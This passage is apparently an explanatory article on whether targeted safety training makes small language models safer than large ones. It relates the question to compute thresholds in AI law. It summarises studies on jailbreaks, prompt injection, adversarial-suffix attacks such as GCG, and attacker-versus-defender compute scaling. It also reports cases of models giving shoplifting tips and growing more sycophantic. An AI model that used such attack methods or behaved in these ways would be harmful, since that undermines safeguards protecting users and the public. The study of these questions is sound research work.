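# Can targeted training make small AI models safer than larger ones, and should policy care?

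## What "small", "safe" and "targeted training" mean

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. Developers usually release each model in several sizes. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion adjustable values. The larger versions cost more to train and run. They also store more knowledge and solve harder problems, which is why they attract most of the concern about misuse.

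Some small models, trained carefully for safety, score better on safety tests than models many times their size. This matters for policy because the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York use size as a proxy for risk. They place extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU, or 10²⁶ in the two states, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. If training can make a small model safer than a large one, size is a poor guide to risk, and regulators would do better to ask how a developer trained the model. But the test results are no argument against the rules if the small model scored better only because nobody gave the large one the same training, or because the small one is too weak to produce anything harmful.

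### How a model gets its behaviour

Engineers call a model's adjustable values parameters. Most of them set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. A model's size usually means its parameter count, the total number of these values.

Training sets these values in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pretraining corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives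 a reward for answers that people prefer.

Developers can influence safety during both pretraining and post-training. Meta's engineers filtered websites likely to contain unsafe content out of the pretraining text, and they added further safety measures in post-training. Targeted training is any choice of data or training step, at either stage, made to change a particular safety behaviour.

Small models can also learn good behaviour from larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Meta similarly used the 405-billion-parameter Llama to improve smaller Llama models during post-training. A small model's good behaviour may therefore depend partly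 on a large model's training.

### Two measures of size

The laws count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A simple formula gives a usable estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters then requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter for each token.

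For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the same figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each token takes 48 billion operations, so a model of this size would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of the same size with an unusually long training run, used 36 trillion.

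The formula is rough. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) puts the same Llama at 9.46 × 10²³ FLOP, 31% above the formula's estimate. Part of the difference may come from computation that grows with the length of the passage a model reads at once, which Kaplan and colleagues left out because it was small in the models they studied. European Commission guidelines (2025) allow developers a similar error, 30%, in their own estimates. A difference of this size doesn't matter when comparing models that differ by a factor of ten.

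N can introduce a bigger error. The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, which is true of "dense" models such as Llama but not of mixture-of-experts models. The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts and runs eight of them per token, plus one that is always on. According to its developers' report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters in total but only about 32 billion active ones. The research group Epoch AI advises counting only the experts in use when estimating compute for such models. Using K2's total instead gives 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times the correct figure, and wrongly puts the model above the EU's line.

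The table below compares K2 with four dense models. The figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The K2 total comes from applying the formula to K2's 32 billion active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
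| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Parameter count and training compute can rank models differently. Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many parameters as the largest Llama, but training it took about a thirteenth of the compute, even though the two models trained on almost the same amount of text. GPT-3 was considered enormous in its day, but training it took less than half as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

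Among dense models, too, the one with fewer parameters can use more training compute. The Commission's guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, and one with 3.8 billion parameters that used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens.

Neither parameter count nor compute is enough to show what a model can do. Parameter count leaves out how much data the model was trained on, and compute doesn't capture the ability added by parameters that sit idle for most tokens. Moonshot's researchers found that when they added more experts but kept the number of active parameters fixed, prediction error kept falling, although the computation per token stayed the same. A model with 48 times as many experts as it ran at once needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given error than one with eight times as many.

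Recent open models have taken this design further. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion, according to its model card. If Moonshot had trained K3 on the same amount of text as K2, the training compute would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

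Distillation also makes compute a less reliable measure of ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of a student model does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but must count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers unless those answers are public.

### Three meanings of "safer"

Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. This is a reasonable goal, but no single test measures it. Researchers who report that one model is safer than another have usually measured something narrower, and what they measured matters a good deal.

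"Safe" often refers to a model's default behaviour, meaning how it responds to ordinary requests when nobody is attacking it. A tester can measure this by sending a fixed list of prompts and grading whether the model states falsehoods, flatters the user or answers plainly dangerous questions.

Attack resistance is how well the same good behaviour holds up when a user tries to break it with prompts, which is called jailbreaking. The user might present a forbidden request as a scene from a novel or spread it over several innocent-looking questions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer. This rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, so rates from different test sets are hard to compare.

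Worst-case capability is the most harmful thing a model can help with once its safeguards are gone. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor for abuse and fix weaknesses after release. It can't monitor or fix copies that others have downloaded, and users can fine-tune those copies to stop refusing harmful requests.

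A small open-weight model might refuse every direct question about growing a dangerous pathogen but answer one time in three when the question is rephrased as fiction. Its default behaviour is excellent, but its attack resistance is poor. A second model, never trained to refuse and with no virology in its pretraining text, might try to answer every such question and get the biology wrong. A test that counts refusals would rank the first model far ahead, even though it would be more useful to someone who wanted to grow the pathogen.

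The second model is safe by incapacity, meaning it gives no harmful answer only because it cannot understand the request or produce a useful reply. Small models are the most likely to benefit from this, and the benefit can be misleading. If an attacker hides a request in a cipher the model cannot read, the attack fails and the attack success rate falls, even though the developer's safety training played no part. The protection is real while the model stays weak, but it could disappear in the next, more capable version.

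### The matched comparison

Suppose, then, that a small model with safety training has a lower attack success rate than a large model. Two things differ between them, size and training, and the result alone cannot separate the two. What would separate them is a matched comparison, a test in which small and large models receive the same safety training, so that only size differs. With untrained versions of both models added, the test has four cells. The attack success rates here are invented:

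| | Without the safety training | With the safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 15% |
| Large model | 40% | 5% |

Suppose a small model with targeted training scores 15%, where lower is safer, and a large model without that training scores 40%. A headline could truthfully report that the small model beat the large one, but with the same training, the large model would score 5%. In this example, training matters more than size, and the results are no reason to prefer small models.

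Suppose the 5% were 25%, so that both models had the same training, and the small model were still safer. Risk would then rise with size, which would give some support to a rule that singles out large models, even though the result looks like a stronger argument against one. The case against using size as a guide requires only the weaker finding that a change in training can outweigh a large difference in size.

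"The same training" can mean the same data or the same compute, and researchers comparing models of different sizes have to choose which to hold fixed. Suppose they fine-tune two models on the same 100 million tokens of safety examples. By the formula, this takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters and about fifty times as much for one with 405 billion. Both amounts are tiny compared with pretraining. For the smaller model, fine-tuning adds less than a hundred-thousandth to the pretraining compute, so it may change the model's behaviour a great deal while leaving its position relative to any legal compute threshold almost unchanged. This is also true of fine-tuning that removes safeguards.

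Models released in the same family can also differ in more than size. Meta used the largest model in one family to help post-train the 8-billion-parameter model, but it had no larger model in that family to help train the largest.

An experiment by Meta, though on mathematics rather than safety, shows that the same targeted training can help a small model much more than a large one. Its researchers gave the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models the same kind of extra practice late in pretraining, using the training problems from two mathematics tests. The small model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 6.4% on a harder test called MATH. The large model barely improved, which the researchers took to mean that it could already reason well enough without the practice.

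Safety may not follow the same pattern. A large model may learn arithmetic from general text without special training, but it is much less clear that it would learn to refuse dangerous requests that way.

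## InstructGPT and TruthfulQA: the first evidence that training could beat size

Two papers from 2021 and 2022 gave the first well-known support to the idea that training could beat size. Both tested GPT-3 and other models that are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They are still worth examining because people continue to cite the headline results, and the less-cited figures behind them come close to a matched comparison.

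### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 had only been pretrained. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story prompts instead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to do what users asked, creating InstructGPT. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps.

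First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score, r. Training adjusts the scores until this formula predicts the contractors' choices as well as possible:

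P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%.

In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's parameters to raise the scores. A model trained only to score well can drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty of 0.02 × ln(p_new / p_old) from the score, where p_new and p_old are the answer's probabilities after and before this step. An answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses about 0.14 points. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's pretraining text, because without it the model got worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension.

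OpenAI trained InstructGPT models at three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3.

### What people preferred

The contractors then judged answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They did so even when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions.

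The large model in that comparison had not received the training. When the researchers trained a 175-billion-parameter version, the contractors preferred it to the untrained model of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when the untrained model was given worked examples. The training therefore mattered more than a hundredfold increase in size, at least to these contractors, but that isn't a reason to choose a small model.

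People can also prefer a model's answers even when those answers are unsafe. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and they reversed that order only for the final evaluation. Their paper includes a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3 replied with a list of unrelated questions, while the large InstructGPT model gave a paragraph of usable tips. GPT-3 was safe on this prompt because it couldn't give a useful answer, and the training made the model able to give one.

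The toxicity results show the same problem. The researchers had the models complete sentences and used an automatic tool to score the completions from 0 to 1 (most toxic). With no instruction about tone, InstructGPT and GPT-3 scored almost the same: 0.228 each at 1.3 billion parameters, and 0.234 against 0.231 at 175 billion. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful language, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3, at 0.179 against 0.211 for the small models and 0.196 against 0.233 for the large ones. When the prompt asked for the most offensive language possible, the large InstructGPT rose to 0.400, well above GPT-3's 0.285. The smallest InstructGPT reached only 0.263, perhaps because it was worse at following the instruction. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that a model that follows instructions may be easier to misuse.

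### Why larger models repeated more falsehoods

The second paper, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), seemed to show that size itself could do harm. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions test for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. A larger model predicts its training text more accurately, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but be more likely to repeat common myths.

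When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the 175-billion-parameter version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The table gives GPT-3's results by model size, as judged by the authors. An answer is true if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" counts as true. An answer is informative if it bears on the question. The last column is the second column minus the third.

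| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The smallest model was the most truthful because it said less, and it gave fewer answers that were both true and informative than any other model. But the largest model gave substantive falsehoods 79% of the time, compared with 59% for the smallest, a difference that matters to a user who might believe them. With a prompt that encouraged care, the largest model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

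TruthfulQA's choice of questions tilted the test against the largest model. The paper selected 437 of them after discarding candidates that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest, a smaller drop than on the full set, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did worst. Two other checks support the paper's explanation. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models not used to choose the questions, also became less truthful with size. And larger models did better when a few words were changed to turn each question into ordinary trivia, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the trouble, not the phrasing.

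### InstructGPT on the same test

Ouyang and colleagues ran TruthfulQA on GPT-3 and InstructGPT at all three sizes. The InstructGPT models were all trained with the same human data and reward model, so this is close to a matched comparison. An automatic judge scored the answers, and the paper's GPT-3 figures differ somewhat from those of Lin and colleagues.

| Parameters | GPT-3, true | InstructGPT, true | GPT-3, true and informative | InstructGPT, true and informative |
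|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2% | 29.7% | 19.3% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 22.0% | 47.6% | 18.6% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 28.4% | 71.2% | 25.1% | 68.9% |

The small InstructGPT beat the large GPT-3 by only about one point on truthfulness and three points on answers that were both truthful and informative. The small InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than the model of the same size without this training, while the large model gained 43 points from it. Meta's researchers saw the opposite in mathematics, where the small model gained most.

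The small model's score also depended heavily on whether pretraining text was mixed into the last training step. Without it, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers 54.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as the 175-billion-parameter model without the targeted training. The larger model still did better when trained the same way, reaching 75.5%.

A sentence or two in the prompt could also reverse the ranking. When the researchers told the models to research each answer carefully and reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without InstructGPT's additional training gave true answers 57.0% of the time, and the small InstructGPT did so 35.5% of the time. But most of the large model's true answers were uninformative.

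### Inverse scaling and its reversals

Inverse scaling is when performance on a task gets worse as models grow. To find more cases, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest with a top prize of $100,000, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They tested the 99 submissions on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none met the standard for a higher prize.

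In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence containing a typo, and larger models corrected the typo more often than smaller ones. Another task redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes. Larger models may rely more on memorised text than on the prompt, or copy bad patterns in their training data. They may also solve an easier problem that resembles the real one, or learn the wrong lesson from misleading examples.

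Most of these tasks are only loosely related to safety. The clearest exception is Prompt Injection, in which the model must ignore instructions that appear later in the text. This matters when a model reads web pages or emails that an attacker may have written.

Many of the trends did not continue in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance followed a U-shape, falling with size and then rising again. Performance improved steadily on one task and still got worse on four, including Prompt Injection. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four.

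Wei and colleagues guessed that medium-sized models are just capable enough to solve the easier problem instead of the intended one, while the largest can ignore it, but they did not test this. They also warned that a U-shaped trend does not mean the task is solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest. PaLM's training compute was about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold. Trends that reverse below the threshold are a poor basis for predicting whether models above it will do better or worse.

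Inverse scaling still appears in a minority of tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one, all involving models that process both images and text. Asking the models to reason step by step eliminated the typical lead, though about a quarter of the smaller models kept a clear one. These tests mostly measure reasoning and perception, not safety.

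### After models of every size received the training

Lin and colleagues soon added newer models to their results. Among the larger sizes, InstructGPT became more truthful as size increased, and so did a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, Anthropic's model still became less truthful as size increased.

By 2023, larger models were more truthful even without safety fine-tuning. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 70 billion in models without this tuning. Their toxicity showed no clear trend with size. The safety-tuned chat versions scored 14 to 24 points higher on TruthfulQA, and their toxic output fell to practically zero at every size.

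*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) offers a cleaner matched comparison, though over a narrow range of sizes. The study fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the same sets of instructions and answers. Training on answers written by GPT-4 raised the smaller model's TruthfulQA score from 26.2% to 51.2%. The larger model scored 23.6% before tuning and 56.7% after the same training. Toxic output fell from 85.4% to 3.9% in the smaller model and from 82.6% to 1.2% in the larger. Other training sets did almost nothing, and one made of programming exercises made the larger model more toxic, so the choice of data mattered far more than a doubling in size.

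A high TruthfulQA score is now weaker evidence of safety training than it once was. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and training compute. TruthfulQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with ability and 0.83 with compute, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. Models trained with more compute usually scored higher, the reverse of the original result.

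The test has also become less useful. Current models come close to the human score on its official two-choice version, released in 2025. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, could tell its true answers from its false ones 69% of the time without reading the questions, using only features such as length and number of negations. Newer tests such as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) are designed to separate honesty from accuracy.

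Human preference, the measure behind InstructGPT's headline result, also favours more capable models. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between general ability and rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But more capable chat models were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. General ability had a correlation of −0.67 with scores on a sycophancy test, where a higher score means less sycophancy. The trend was almost as strong in models without chat training. Preference training may add to the problem, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes post-trained models as more sycophantic than the base models they come from.

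## Jailbreak tests across model sizes

TruthfulQA and the preference tests measured default behaviour. Resistance to attacks could depend on size differently. A larger model may be better at spotting a disguised harmful request, but it may also be better at following an attacker's instructions. Studies disagree on the effect of size, partly because researchers used different prompts and counted incoherent replies differently. All of the studies test attacks that change only the prompt, and none covers a user who retrains a model to remove its safeguards.

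### A controlled experiment

The closest thing to a matched comparison is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California. The team tested two families of models. Pythia is a set of ten research models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is more capable, and the team used versions with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

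In most of the experiments, the researchers tested the models as classifiers, which read a text and pick one of two labels, rather than as chatbots. They fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. Two tasks were detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. Two more used people's judgements of which chatbot answer was more helpful or less harmful. The last two were artificial puzzles about matching passwords and comparing the lengths of words. Three automated attacks then added text to each example to make the classifier choose the wrong label. One tried random text, and the other two, GCG and BEAST, searched for text that worked.

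Classifiers made it possible to compare models of very different sizes fairly. Even the smallest Pythia model labelled 98% of emails correctly, whereas a chatbot that small could hardly hold a conversation. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if the model had labelled the example correctly beforehand, so they did not mistake ordinary errors for successful attacks.

Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word lengths size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. Every model was fine-tuned the same way for its task, so this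 is good evidence that size alone does not reliably make a model harder to attack.

The team also ran one test on chat models, using safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Here resistance improved steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think the larger models had learned more from their safety training. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because Alibaba has published little about how it trained each size. The models also faced different questions, because the researchers attacked only those that a model refused when asked directly. The smallest model refused 56% of the questions, and the largest refused 98%.

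### What adversarial training changes

The researchers then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round of this adversarial training, they generated 200 new attacks against the current version of the model and added them to a pool. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

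Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore less data, to reach a given level of resistance. They still needed more compute overall, because the saving in data was too small to offset the extra compute a larger model uses on each token. A developer with few examples of attacks would therefore do better with a large model, and one with little compute would do better with a small one.

Large and small models benefited about equally from the training. Any advantage the larger models started with remained but did not grow. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the same training improved the largest model's truthfulness far more than the smallest's.

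Attackers can use attacks other than the one a developer trained against. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the researchers moved the added text slightly within the prompt, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When they moved it further, no model was reliably protected. A small model that resists every attack its developer has tried may therefore be less prepared than a large one for a new variant.

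### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

The attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more compute, even against models with adversarial training. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time on the spam task. They plotted this against the compute spent on adversarial training, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to this formula:

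A = k × D^s

Here A is the attack compute per example and D is the compute used for adversarial training, both as a share of the model's pretraining compute. The slope of the line is s, and k is a constant for each model. If s were 1, doubling both A and D would leave the attacker's success rate unchanged. For every model in the study, s was less than 1, so the attacker gained more than the defender when both doubled their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if a developer doubled D, the attacker would need only 41% more compute to keep the same success rate.

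Larger models took more compute to attack when the same share of compute was used to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues as models grow. That is a long extrapolation from spam filters with fewer than 12 billion parameters. An advantage that depends on growth also wouldn't help a developer who wanted to keep the model small.

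These results apply most directly to guard models, which are classifiers too. For chatbots, most of the evidence comes from tests of released models, which their developers may have trained differently at each size.

### Why the smallest Gemma looks both safe and unsafe

The safety gap between Google's smaller and larger Gemma 3 models depends on the test. On older, fixed tests, the four models had scored within about one percentage point of each other. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a language model to write new prompts, partly from records of real incidents involving AI, to avoid prompts that models might have seen in training. On these 1,768 prompts, the share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 14.5% for the one with 27 billion. The larger model often gave an ethical warning and then the harmful answer in full.

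Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, found the opposite. They tested ten open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompt-injection attempts, which try to make a model abandon its instructions. The smallest Gemma 3 model failed 63% of the time, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family failed 71% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter models in both families never failed.

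| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe answers, Deniz and colleagues | Prompt-injection failures, Jaiswal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.2% | 62.8% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% | 0% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | not tested |
| 27 billion | 14.5% | not tested |

Part of the explanation is that the prompts were different. Jaiswal and colleagues took many of theirs from online forums and code repositories where people share jailbreaks. A small model might refuse a newly written harmful request but comply with one of these.

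The studies also graded answers differently. Deniz and colleagues used a safety classifier to flag unsafe answers. Jaiswal and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer meaningfully complied with the attacker's aim, and they counted partial compliance as failure. A small model could therefore fail their test by giving a poor answer that partly complied but was of little use to the attacker.

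Some of the small Gemma's good score may also be safety by incapacity. Deniz and colleagues describe two prompts on which it did better than the largest version. It refused one outright and answered the other with only general advice. On their test of factual knowledge, it gave wrong answers 54% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest Gemma 3. The unsafe rate does not separate its refusals from answers that were harmless because the model knew too little.

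The scores of 0% are even harder to trust. Jaiswal and colleagues counted an empty reply as a successful defence, and they report that two of the models that never failed, Phi-3 and Mistral, often returned nothing. They do not say how often this happened with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. All four models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed at least 30% of the time, while none of the six larger ones ever failed. Such a clean split across families with different safety training suggests that something other than size affected the results.

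A second test in the same study, with 73 jailbreak prompts, supports this suspicion. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had never failed the first test, but it gave a harmful answer in 36 of the 52 replies it completed. The 1-billion-parameter version did so in only 7 of 42. Qwen3 1.7B, the worst model in the first test, failed in 8 of 55. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had no failures because it completed no replies. Only the small Gemma did badly on both tests, failing in 49 of 53 replies on the second.

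The rise in unsafe answers reported by Deniz and colleagues also calls for some caution. Their main results rate the largest Gemma 3 model as 85.5% safe, but a comparison of two automated judges elsewhere in the paper gives only 13.5% for the same model and judge. Other model families also did not follow Gemma's pattern. Five models in the newer Qwen 3.5 family, with 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers 0.9% to 1.4% of the time, with no clear trend. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did so 48% of the time.

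Comparisons between Gemma 3 and these other families are rough. In the sexual content category, Gemma 3's percentages are consistent with a set of 124 prompts and the other models' with a set of 103, so Gemma 3 probably answered a somewhat different list. Different prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1% and 48%, however, and those two figures are for Qwen and Llama, which seem to have had the same list.

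### Families in which larger models resisted better

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found a much stronger benefit from size. The study gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first as plain questions and then inside published jailbreak prompts. With the jailbreaks, attack success in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion.

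Small models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks mainly because they were already weaker on plain requests. Attack success rose by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 11 for the largest. Because the smallest started from a higher rate, Pal compared the odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the attack success rate. The smallest model's success rate on plain requests was 11.8%, or odds of 0.13, and the jailbreaks raised the odds to 2.42, about 18 times as high. For the largest model, the odds rose about eightfold, from 0.018 to 0.144. Across all twelve models, they rose by a factor of between 6 and 18. After allowing for likely errors by the automated judge, Pal found that this factor was almost the same for small and large models.

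The models in Pal's study differed in several ways besides size, although Pal calls the study controlled. The small models ran on a free cloud computer, compressed to four bits per parameter, while companies hosted the large ones and might have added their own filters. The models also used different settings for choosing each next word. In another part of the study, Pal tested a hosted copy of Qwen2.5 7B with a partly different set of jailbreaks. Attack success averaged 48%, close to the 51% for the compressed copy, so hosting probably explains little of the drop to 12.6% in the 72-billion-parameter model.

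Incoherent replies matter more, because the judge counted some of them as successful attacks. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer 31% of the time. As a harsh check, Pal subtracted every such reply from each model's attack success rate. The 7-billion-parameter model then had almost no advantage over the smallest (38.9% against 39.7%), but the largest model still had a much lower rate, at 11.2%.

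Two models did not fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 25.4%, less than half that of the Llama model with 3 billion. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters, had a rate of 41.0%. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters per token, which makes its result less surprising, and it was also the oldest model in the study.

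According to Pal, the earlier HarmBench paper found no link between size and resistance within a model family and concluded that training data and methods mattered more. HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues published in 2024, is a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, and the paper covered families with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Pal suggests that the new result may differ because it includes much smaller models and uses fixed jailbreaks, whereas some attacks search for weaknesses in each model. The first reason doesn't explain the result for Qwen2.5, where the biggest drop came between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range HarmBench covered. The second is more convincing. Pal cites work by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) on models that DeepSeek made by distillation, in which the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for weaknesses, rose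 from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

### When a failed attack is not a refusal

Pal's judge sometimes counted garbled replies as successful attacks, which made small models look less safe. Most tests have the opposite bias because they count garbled replies as safe. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by reporting garbled replies separately.

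Choi and colleagues' benchmark covers ten countries, with 450 jailbreak prompts in a local language for each. Many of the prompts concern local forms of crime or conflict, such as a housing fraud specific to South Korea. They tested ten leading models on every country's prompts, and 27 models built for particular languages on their own country's prompts. They sorted the replies into successful attacks, refusals by a model that had recognised the request, and irrelevant or incoherent replies. The table gives the results for five of the local models.

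| Model | Parameters | Attack succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 1.3 billion | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Kumru (Türkiye) | 2 billion | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Teuken (Germany) | 7 billion | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
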